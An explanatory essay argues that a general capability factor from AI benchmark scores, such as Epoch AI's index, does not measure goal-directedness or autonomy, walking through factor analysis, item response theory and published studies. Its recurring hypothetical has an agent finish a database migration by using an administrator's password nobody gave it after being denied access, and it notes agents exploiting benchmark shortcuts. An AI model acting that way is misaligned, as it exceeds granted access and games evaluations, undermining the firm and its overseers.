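# Why a general capability factor does not measure goal-directedness or autonomy in AI systems

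## The claim and its terms

A general capability factor is a statistical summary of how AI models perform on tests. Developers and independent evaluators run language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others, and the general factor is a single unobserved variable that accounts for much of this correlation. A model's factor score is its estimated position on that variable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, is based on the same idea. A high score does not imply that a model pursues goals persistently or acts on its own.

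People want a single number because individual benchmarks have a short useful life, which Epoch AI puts at one to three years. After that, the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Some people also read the number as a measure of danger, which has a basis in European law. The EU's AI Act ties "systemic risk" to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign under that Act, makes benchmark scores one of three conditions for treating a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one.

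Suppose a model that answers graduate-level physics and chemistry questions almost without error is given a week-long task of moving a firm's customer records from an old database to a new one. It may stop on the second day with half the records copied, it may finish, or it may finish by using an administrator's password that nobody gave it, after the old database denied it access. Its science score is the same in all three cases. That score may well help predict whether the model can finish, but it does not measure whether the model keeps going when the work turns tedious or which limits it respects.

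### Static and agentic benchmarks

The science questions form a static benchmark, a test of separate questions that the model answers once each, with no environment to act in. In an agentic benchmark, the model takes many actions in an environment and receives a score for the result. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts two machine vision tasks: visual question answering, where the model has a fixed view of a scene, and embodied question answering, where a system asked for the room with the blue couch has to move through the house to find the couch before replying. Both tasks can use the same question, but embodied question answering adds a sequence of choices, so an early wrong turn causes problems later.

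A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a scaffold, the software that turns its text into actions and returns the results. The *benchpress score matrix*, a public table of benchmark results, lists a command shell and an editor as the standard tools for one coding benchmark and a terminal for another. An agentic score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

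A capability is something a model can do, such as solve a quadratic equation, when it makes full use of its abilities. Evaluators infer capabilities from scores, and the inference can be wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that fails a false-belief test, which checks whether it can track another person's mistaken belief, because it cannot reply in the required format. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show that it can track the belief.

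A propensity is what a model tends to do, given what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. Both do worse on average than if they had chosen the 50% chance of $30, though either may be able to calculate these averages.

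The difference shows up in the mathematics. Item response theory, the standard statistical model of test-taking, gives the probability of success on a task as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where θ is the model's capability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. More capability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

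$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. (The factor A scales the peak to 1.) If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary capability curve. On this account, a model cannot have too much of a capability. When the researchers raised and lowered the propensities of six model families, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone.

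Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that the ECI uses the ordinary capability curve, so it can rank models by a trait that always helps. It has no term for a trait that helps up to a point and does harm beyond it. Persistence seems to be such a trait, since a model with too little of it leaves the records half copied, while one with too much ends up using the borrowed password.

Goal-directedness is one of many propensities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The paper compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities, so a weak model can be fully goal-directed and still perform poorly. Most of the models tested could estimate a block's height reasonably well from noisy measurements when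 that was the whole task, but they did much worse when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

Other researchers use "goal-directedness" differently. Everitt and colleagues criticize AI research for often equating it with task performance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a common method that compares an agent's actions with an optimal policy, the best possible way to reach the goal. If goal-directedness just means doing well at the task, a success score measures it by definition. But a clumsy model that tries everything and a skilled one that gives up halfway can then get the same score. The narrower definition distinguishes them, which is a good reason to prefer it.

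Long-horizon planning is a capability, although it too sounds like agency. It is the ability to choose and order steps whose benefits come much later. A model with this ability would schedule a backup of the old database for Monday because Thursday's step will erase it. A model may be able to draw up an excellent plan for the week and still not follow it. The *Code of Practice* lists long-horizon planning among model capabilities and puts "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" under propensities.

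### Autonomy

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human instruction or approval, and it depends largely on factors outside the model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision. An agent that does well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) presents a framework for organisations in which an agent's capability level informs but does not determine how much autonomy it may have.

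Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users' habits and trust can therefore change a system's autonomy without any change in its benchmark scores.

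Autonomy also depends partly on the model itself. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction and distinguishes it from efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The *Code of Practice* lists autonomy both as a capability "to operate autonomously" and, as "degree of model autonomy", among the conditions of a model's release and use. Including it in both places is probably right, because a model that cannot recover from its own errors will not work alone for long, whatever its permissions. Propensity matters as well. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A benchmark score bears mainly on a model's ability to work alone, while other people decide whether it is permitted to.

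### Two readings of the claim

"Agency" is a loose word that covers both goal-directedness and autonomy. Lassiter and Bent found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. They treat goal-directedness and autonomy as separate dimensions and add three more: interaction with an environment, learning, and coherence over time.

The statement that a capability factor gives no information about agency can then mean two things. It can be a claim about meaning, that a factor score does not estimate goal-directedness or autonomy in the way that a thermometer reading estimates temperature. Or it can be a claim about data, that factor scores do not predict how well models do on agentic benchmarks. The claim about data is much weaker, and anyone who defends both claims together will needlessly lose the argument about meaning.

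The claim about meaning can be true while the claim about data is false, because a score can correlate with something it does not measure. Children's shoe sizes predict their reading scores, since older children have bigger feet and read better, but shoe size does not measure reading. Such a correlation can arise in language models in at least two ways. First, agentic tasks draw on the same knowledge and reasoning as exam questions. A model that cannot write correct code will not repair a program however long it persists. Second, developers improve many things at once. A new release may come with more training in both science and tool use, so both kinds of score go up even if neither improvement caused the other.

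A factor score could forecast agentic success well across a hundred models and still not help in the database case, because two models with equal scores may differ in whether they give up or overreach. To overturn the claim about what the score means, a researcher would have to show that models of equal ability but different persistence reliably receive different factor scores because of that difference in persistence. A high correlation with agentic benchmarks does not show this.

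### What goes into a current index

One familiar argument for the claim runs as follows: the factor comes from quiz questions, quiz questions involve no action, and so the factor cannot concern action. Its first premise is out of date. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the ECI, up from the 41 that Epoch AI counted in an earlier overview. Plenty of them are static. GPQA Diamond consists of hard science questions, and old question sets such as MMLU and HellaSwag remain in the fit, which Epoch AI explains as a way to extend the index back in time. But at least a dozen are agentic, among them these:

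| Benchmark in the ECI | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair reported faults in real open-source programs |
| OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a desktop computer |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete technical jobs at a command line |
| The Agent Company | Do an employee's tasks in a simulated software firm |
| APEX-Agents | Carry out long professional assignments |
| Remote Labor Index | Deliver freelance projects |
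| METR Time Horizons | Complete tasks of increasing length, in skilled-human working time |
| MirrorCode | Write substantial programs without human help |
| BALROG | Play video games |
| Cybench | Solve hacking exercises |

The list also includes EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The ECI is not the only index that includes tests of agents. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index* averages three tests of coding agents with equal weights, according to its methodology.

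The old argument therefore fails, and the claim has to cover success scores of every kind, including agentic ones. It can do so because Epoch AI's fit uses only benchmark performance, with each benchmark contributing one number between 0 and 1 for each model. Suppose the database job were a benchmark task with no partial credit. A run that ended on the second day for lack of skill and a run that ended because the model simply stopped would both score zero. The run with the borrowed password would get full marks unless the benchmark's designers had thought to check for it. Lassiter and Bent, describing a project to standardise agent evaluation, report that agents often exploit shortcuts and that current evaluations seldom detect or penalise them.

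The general capability factor leaves out autonomy for a different reason. Agentic tests commonly let the model work without human involvement. Anthropic says that METR's long-task evaluations, which measure how long a task AI models can complete, take place in an idealised setting without human interaction or real-world consequences. When every model has the same freedom to act, differences in that freedom cannot explain differences in the scores.

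When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance from different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI also keeps only the highest "to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities". This is sensible for measuring capability, but it discards information about propensity, which shows in what a model usually does and how much its behavior varies between runs.

The index mixes static and agentic scores, which also complicates the claim about data. It cannot show whether static scores predict agentic ones, because it would partly be predicting its own inputs. Testing the claim requires fitting the factor to static benchmarks alone, then checking how well it predicts the agentic results.

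## How a general factor is computed from benchmark scores

Fitting a general factor starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, built such a table for 60 models and 44 tasks, which ranged from answering yes-or-no questions to summarizing news articles. They ran each task with three different prompts, averaged the results, and used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to grade the free-text answers.

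The columns come in different units and some tests are harder than others, so the researcher next standardises the scores. For each benchmark, the researcher subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores are spread. If the average is 60% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a model with 75% gets a standardised score of 1.5. This discards the absolute level of performance, since the standardised scores would stay the same if every model gained 10 points on a benchmark. A general factor therefore describes differences between the models in the table, and a factor score of zero means that a model is average for that table.

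The researcher then correlates every pair of columns. For standardised scores, the correlation is the average product of the models' scores on the two benchmarks. It is close to 1 when each model has similar standardised scores on both, and close to 0 when high scores on one are not associated with high or low scores on the other. With 44 tasks there are 946 correlations, and the researcher computes the loadings from these alone.

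### The one-factor model

The simplest model of the correlations has a single factor:

$$x_j = \lambda_j g + e_j$$

Here x_j is a model's standardised score on benchmark j and g is its position on the general factor. The loading λ_j describes how strongly the benchmark moves with the factor, and e_j is the remainder, which combines whatever is peculiar to that benchmark with measurement error. The factor has a variance of 1, and the remainders are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other. Two results follow:

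$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 = \lambda_j^2 + \psi_j$$

The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Each benchmark's variance splits into a common part, λ_j², and a unique part, ψ_j.

Take three benchmarks: a science quiz, a programming test and a test of database migrations like the one described earlier. Suppose their loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The quiz then correlates 0.72 with the programming test and 0.63 with the migration test, and the programming and migration tests correlate 0.56 with each other. A researcher sees only these three correlations and has to work backwards. Multiplying the two that involve the quiz and dividing by the third cancels the other loadings:

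$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81$$

So the quiz has a loading of 0.9. The same calculation gives squared loadings of 0.64 and 0.49 for the other two benchmarks. The factor therefore accounts for 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in the three benchmarks, and its share of the total variance is the average of these, about 65%. It leaves just over half of the variance between models on the migration test unexplained.

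Three benchmarks cannot show whether one factor is enough, because three correlations determine three loadings exactly. A fourth benchmark allows a check. If its loading is 0.6, it should correlate 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with the others. Suppose the fourth benchmark tests operating a desktop computer, and its correlation with the migration test is 0.70 instead of 0.42. A single factor cannot produce this correlation along with the others, so the researcher adds a second factor for what the two agentic tests have in common. The general form is x = Lf + e, where f lists a model's positions on several factors and L holds every benchmark's loading on each factor. Real correlations never fit perfectly, so software searches for the loadings whose predicted correlations are closest overall to the observed ones.

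### Common factors and principal components

Many analyses of benchmarks use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis, and the two look similar in published papers. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. It does not separate variance that benchmarks share from variance specific to one benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes principal component analysis as a factor model with the error term set to zero. If one benchmark has an unusual answer format that lowers some models' scores, a principal component includes part of that effect in its estimate of ability, while a factor model can assign it to the error term.

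The same three correlations can give different percentages of variance explained, depending on whether the calculation uses a principal component or a common factor, and whether it divides by total or common variance. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues of a set of standardised benchmarks add up to the number of benchmarks. In the three-benchmark example, the first eigenvalue is 2.28 out of 3, so the first principal component accounts for 76% of the total variance. The common factor accounts for 65% of the total variance. It also accounts for 100% of the common variance, because it is the only factor in the model.

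Some published figures are shares of common variance and others are shares of total variance. Kearns's largest factor accounts for 72% of the common variance, although one figure caption in the thesis calls it total variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor that accounts for 75% of the total variance. These percentages aren't directly comparable. If only 80% of the variance in Kearns's data were common, Kearns's factor would account for 58% of the total.

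The advantage of factor models over principal components in estimating ability is less clear than the theory suggests. Kearns left out one of 19 tests at a time and predicted its scores from the others, once with principal components and once with a factor model that also used model size. The factor model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 tests, and its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). This experiment therefore doesn't show that the factor model predicts better, though a common factor is still the better choice for separating what benchmarks share from what they don't.

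### How many factors to keep

A table with 44 columns has 44 eigenvalues, and most of them reflect noise or the quirks of single tests. The Kaiser rule keeps only the factors with eigenvalues above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single standardised benchmark has. In the three-benchmark example, the eigenvalues are 2.28, 0.45 and 0.27, so the rule keeps one factor.

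But noise also produces eigenvalues above 1, especially when there are few models relative to the number of benchmarks. For a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, random matrix theory predicts a largest eigenvalue of about 3.4, with roughly 18 of the 44 above 1. Parallel analysis accounts for this. The researcher generates many random tables of the same shape as the real one, then averages their largest eigenvalues, their second-largest eigenvalues, and so on. The researcher keeps a factor from the real table only if its eigenvalue is larger than the random average for the same rank.

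Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors, using the Kaiser rule and a requirement that the factors together explain at least 85% of the variance. In random data of the same shape, the eighth eigenvalue would be close to 2, so parallel analysis might well have led them to keep fewer. They describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and do not claim it is the one correct number.

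Parallel analysis can also indicate the wrong number of factors. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) cites earlier research that puts the method's failure rate at about 25%. The paper's own results probably include one such failure, since parallel analysis indicated one factor but a one-factor model fitted the data badly.

### Factor scores

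Once the loadings are settled, each model can receive a factor score. Nobody observes g directly, so the score is an estimate. The regression method, which Maimon and colleagues use, takes the form

$$\hat{g} = \lambda^\top R^{-1} x$$

where R is the table of correlations between benchmarks and x is the list of the model's standardised scores. In the three-benchmark example this works out as

$$\hat{g} = 0.59\,x_1 + 0.28\,x_2 + 0.17\,x_3$$

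The science quiz counts for more than three times as much as the migration test, because more of its variance is common.

Suppose model A has standardised scores of 1.5 in science, 1.0 in programming and 0.2 in database migration, while model B has 1.0, 1.0 and 1.9. Both get a factor score of about 1.2. B is far better at database migration, but most of that difference is in the remainder, which is about −0.6 for A and +1.1 for B on the migration test. Someone who has only the factor score cannot recover the remainder.

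### The formula behind the ECI

Epoch AI's index gets to a single number by a different route. It applies the capability curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks:

$$s_{mb} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here s_mb is the score of model m on benchmark b, C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty (the ability at which a model should score 50%) and α_b is the slope. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is 1 unit above the difficulty should score 73%, a model 4 units above it should score 98%, and a model 5 units above it should score 99%. This is why a benchmark on which strong models score near 100% can no longer tell them apart. With a slope of 3, a model only 1 unit above the difficulty should score 95%.

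Rearranging the formula shows how close it is to the one-factor model:

$$\log\frac{s_{mb}}{1-s_{mb}} = \alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the slope corresponds to a loading and ability to g. The remaining term is a constant for each benchmark. Standardisation would remove this constant, but the ECI needs it to compare models that took different tests. If an old model has taken only easy benchmarks and a new one only hard benchmarks, the benchmark difficulties put both models on one scale, as long as other models' results link the two sets. Ordinary factor analysis usually needs a nearly complete table of scores. Kearns, for example, dropped 181 models with missing results.

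The formula doesn't set a zero point or a unit, so the numbers on the published scale are a convention. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The formula also includes only one ability per model. If benchmark scores depended on two separate abilities, the fit would still return one number per model, but with larger errors. The ECI therefore assumes one dimension, and evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the fit.

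### What the studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) report what was, to their knowledge, the first empirical study of the question. They used 29 language models released between 2020 and early 2023 and 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against complexity, and got three, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Together these accounted for 82% of the variance, and the largest accounted for 33%. The three-factor solution fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index where social scientists usually want at least 0.90. This is not surprising with so few language models, and a Bayesian analysis, which handles small samples better, also gave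 three factors.

The next year's data looked much more like a single factor. Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models from the Hugging Face website in March 2024. Many models were near copies, so they reduced the sample to 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with roughly 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. After the one-factor model failed, they fitted a general factor on which all 12 tests load, together with a narrower factor for the knowledge and reading tests. They also had to let three pairs of very similar tests correlate more than the factors predict. The general factor's squared loadings add up to 7.87, and dividing by the 12 tests gives its share of the total variance, 65.6%.

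Haznitrama and colleagues used newer models and harder tests, analyzing the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. They kept one factor, based on parallel analysis. The loadings range from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, the science test, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Most of the benchmarks are static, but two are agentic. Terminal-Bench has a loading of 0.83, and τ-Bench, in which a model deals with a simulated customer, has a loading of 0.82.

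| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | Hull method | 3, correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 puzzle tests | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% threshold | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

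### Taking model size out

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a general factor might be little more than a record of size. Kearns tested this on open models that ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The tests were the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as spotting sarcasm or tracking objects as people swap them. Kearns fitted a curve that predicts each score from the logarithm of the parameter count, subtracted the prediction and correlated what was left over. (A researcher can remove release date in the same way.)

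The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the 19 tests' total variance. Parallel analysis suggested six factors instead of five, though the sixth barely met the threshold.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for scale. The numbers seem to support a weaker claim, that size explains part of the general factor but leaves a good deal of it unexplained.

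The tests still correlate moderately after controlling for model size, and size only partly predicted the factor scores (R² = 0.47). In Kearns's favour, parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since two models of equal size can differ greatly in how much data and computation went into training them. Controlling for a better measure of scale might remove more of the correlation.

In another result from the thesis, switching from raw scores to log-odds split the factor with 72% of the common variance into factors with 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size to the log-odds model barely changed these shares, to 41%, 36% and 14%, so the split is not the stronger support it appears to be.

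The new factors may partly reflect task difficulty. The first rises at the smallest model sizes and loads most heavily on simple tasks such as counting objects. The third appears mainly in the largest models and loads most heavily on multi-step puzzles. Kearns interprets these factors as separate capabilities, but easy tests can correlate with each other because the same models score near the maximum on all of them. Tests can therefore group by difficulty even if they all measure one ability.

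### Why the number of factors differs

The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text. Two of these correlated 0.96 with each other, but only 0.12 and 0.20 with a test of truthful answers, so they formed a factor of their own. The other studies scored answers to tasks and had no such group of tests. Including similar tests can also inflate the general factor. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have happened in their study, where three of the knowledge scores came from the same large exam and correlated 0.98 or 0.99. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual pattern puzzles, the results had almost no correlation (0.09) with an average of standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a battery with many such puzzles could easily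 produce another factor.

The number of factors found also depends on the number of benchmarks and models. A factor with 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks leaves at most 2.5 of the 10 units of eigenvalue for everything else. In the usual form of parallel analysis, with 156 models, a second factor would need an eigenvalue of about 1.3, more than half of what is left, so the test would miss a modest second factor. Two agentic benchmarks are also too few to establish a factor of their own, for the same reason that recovering a loading took three correlations. With 4,395 models, even the largest random eigenvalue is only about 1.14, so small factors pass easily. That threshold assumes that the models are independent, but public leaderboards contain many variants of the same few models. Kearns did not remove these variants, so some of the five factors may be less secure than they look.

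Researchers can also describe the same correlations in different ways. With two or more factors, they can rotate the axes, which changes the loadings but not the predicted correlations. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found correlate with each other at 0.22, 0.43 and 0.51, and a general factor above them could account for those correlations. "Three factors" and "one general factor plus some narrower ones" are therefore similar descriptions of the data.

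Finally, loadings estimated on one generation of models may not hold for the next, even if the benchmarks stay the same, because the models themselves change. In the 2023 sample, some models had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and others had not. Tuned models did better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50), which helped separate the two factors. All 60 models in Maimon and colleagues' table were instruction-tuned, so that contrast could not appear. Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and that the population of models changes far faster than a human one.

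## What shared variance can and cannot show

A general factor describes differences between models, so it does not reflect a trait that all the models share equally. It also does not reflect a trait that no test brings out. And it can predict an outcome well without measuring everything that causes the outcome. Together, these points form the argument that a general capability factor does not measure goal-directedness, however well it predicts agentic scores.

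### Traits that all models share

An analysis of the differences between models cannot detect a trait that they all share equally. Suppose a hundred models had all learned to keep working until a job is done. That persistence might be the main reason any of them can finish a database migration, but standardising the scores would remove its effect. The same is true of a bad habit that all hundred share, such as using an administrator's password without permission.

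The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers with a rival approach to evaluation, points out that a capability will not emerge as a factor if most models of a generation share it or most lack it. Instruction tuning, for example, could help to separate factors only while some models still lacked it.

The choice of benchmarks adds to the problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, argues that designers tune their benchmarks, often unintentionally, to separate current models from each other and from the next few. Evaluators lose interest in a test once every model passes it, so an ability that all models have acquired tends to stop being tested.

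Other kinds of measurement can avoid this limit. The ADeLe Team names 18 capabilities in advance and uses a rubric to rate how much of each one a task demands. A model's level depends on how demanding a task it can manage, so the level can be measured even if every model has the same one. The team used these profiles to predict how 15 models would do on kinds of task left out of the fit. The predictions ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. All 18 scales measure capabilities, though, and the team leaves propensities to later versions.

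### Traits that no test brings out

Factor analysis can only detect traits that affect the test scores. Questions that end after one reply cannot show whether a model gives up on long tasks. Similarly, if a benchmark asks models to move data out of an old database that never denies access, a model that would respect a denial gets the same score as one that would look for a password. Adding thousands more models or questions of the same kind would make the factor loadings more precise, but the tests would still not measure either trait.

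Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that detecting new dimensions of ability requires new benchmarks. The paper applies principal component analysis to models released between 2019 and 2025, adding them in order of release. On four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component never turned by more than 0.57 degrees as new models were added. When the science test GPQA Diamond was included as a fifth benchmark, adding one model, DeepSeek V3, turned the component by 6.4 degrees.

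The factor's stability depended on which tests were in the battery. But the component turned by only 6.4 degrees, which left it almost the same, and parallel analysis found only one component either way. The result therefore illustrates Krakauer's argument but does not prove it.

### Prediction without measurement

A made-up example shows how a factor can predict agentic success and still miss goal-directedness. All the numbers in it are invented. Let g be a model's general factor and d its goal-directedness, each with a variance of 1, and let them be independent. The model's agentic score is

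$$y = 0.8g + 0.4d + e, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(e) = 0.20$$

The variance of the agentic score y is 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.20 = 1. The general factor g correlates 0.8 with y and accounts for 64% of its variance, which most forecasters would find satisfactory. But g has zero correlation with goal-directedness d, so knowing g gives no information about d, even though d is a cause of success and accounts for 16% of the variance in y.

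Now suppose that laboratories train both, so that g and d correlate 0.6. The correlation between g and the agentic score becomes

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{1 + 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}} = \frac{1.04}{1.18} \approx 0.88$$

The prediction has improved because models with a high g now tend to have a high d as well, but g and d affect the score exactly as they did before. At any fixed value of g, 64% of the variance in d remains (1 − 0.6²). If both traits follow a bell curve, about 23% of models whose g is one standard deviation above average are below average in goal-directedness, compared with 50% if the traits were independent. The factor score is now a useful hint about d, but still a poor substitute for measuring d directly.

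The use of g as a hint about d also depends on laboratories continuing their current practices. In the second version, the best forecast of y rises by 1.04 for each unit of g. If one laboratory improves g and leaves d alone, its agentic score, y, rises by only 0.8 per unit, so the forecast is too high. A trait can also matter when models differ little in it. If models differed only a quarter as much in d, its direct contribution to the variance of y would fall from 0.16 to 0.01, but each unit of d would affect y as much as before.

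The example favours the claim by assuming that g comes from tests that do not draw on goal-directedness at all, which may not be true of an index with a dozen agentic benchmarks. Suppose that g and d are independent and that every benchmark depends twice as much on g as on d. A single factor would fit the correlations perfectly, but it would be a blend that correlates about 0.89 with g and 0.45 with d. Two models of equal ability and different persistence would then get different factor scores, which would be evidence against the claim. Even so, the score alone could not distinguish an able model that gives up from a less able one that keeps going.

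A test of one trait can help predict how people perform without measuring the other traits that affect performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples with 40,740 people and found an average correlation of 0.16 before statistical corrections, which means that cognitive ability accounted for less than 3% of the variance in job performance. An employer might still find a cognitive ability test useful for hiring, but would be wrong to read it as a measure of diligence.

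### Maximal and typical performance

Psychologists have long separated what people can do when they try from what they usually do. In 1960 Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, such as ability tests, from tests of typical performance, such as personality questionnaires. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to work. On their account, people perform at their maximum when they know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and only have to sustain the effort briefly. Everyone's motivation is then high, so differences in performance come mostly from ability.

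In *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), Klehe and Anderson tested this account on 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up computer hardware prices in two online catalogues. They wanted the task to be tiring, and eight other students left early because they found it too strenuous or too boring. The computers had games and open internet access. About halfway through, the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes and left again.

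| | Alone, before | Watched | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of performance with time on task | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of performance with knowledge | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

As the account predicts, knowledge mattered more while the experimenter was in the room. Performance in those five minutes correlated 0.65 with performance before and 0.49 with performance after. Five minutes is a short sample, and correcting for the reliabilities that Klehe and Anderson report raises these correlations to roughly 0.90 and 0.72. Measurement error therefore explains some of why the correlations fall short of 1, but even after the correction, the students' best five minutes predicted their later work imperfectly.

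Static benchmarks closely resemble tests of maximum performance. Their questions are short, and Epoch AI's practice of keeping each model's highest score strengthens the resemblance. Because short questions give a model no time to drift off task, the scores can't reflect differences in persistence.

In other ways the analogy is weak. The human gap comes largely from motivation, and a model has no obvious equivalent of getting bored or working less hard when unsupervised. How much effort it spends depends partly on a setting the developer or user picks. A model might recognise that it is being tested, but this need not improve its score, and its training could even lead it to do worse. It is also unclear what counts as typical performance for a system that runs in thousands of products with different prompts, tools and permissions. Some of those products may have better scaffolds than the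 benchmark, in which case the model's everyday performance can exceed its measured maximum.

Agentic benchmark scores can reflect both capability and persistence. Benchmark designers usually want to measure the best a model can do, but a model also has to persist to finish a task that takes hours.

### Common cause, sampling and mutual reinforcement

Even as a summary of ability, a general factor does not explain why the scores correlate. Krakauer borrows a distinction from intelligence research between psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, and psychological g, a single capacity that causes the regularity. One can accept that the regularity exists without accepting that a single capacity causes it.

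The common-cause explanation attributes the general factor to a single source. Charles Spearman, who introduced the factor in 1904, thought of this source as a kind of mental energy, and later candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports that none of these is generally accepted as the single cause. For language models, the obvious candidate is the scale of training.

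Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory does without a general capacity. Thomson supposed that the mind has many small, unrelated abilities and that each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 such abilities with equal variance, and benchmark j draws on a random share p_j of them. Benchmarks j and k then have about 100 p_j p_k abilities in common, and the correlation between them is

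$$r_{jk} = \frac{100\,p_j p_k}{\sqrt{100\,p_j \times 100\,p_k}} = \sqrt{p_j}\,\sqrt{p_k}$$

This has the same form as the one-factor model, with √p_j in place of the loading. If the science quiz draws on 81 of the abilities, the programming test on 64 and the migration test on 49, the expected pairwise correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a single factor produced the same correlations earlier. In the sampling version, a high factor score just means that a model is good at many small things.

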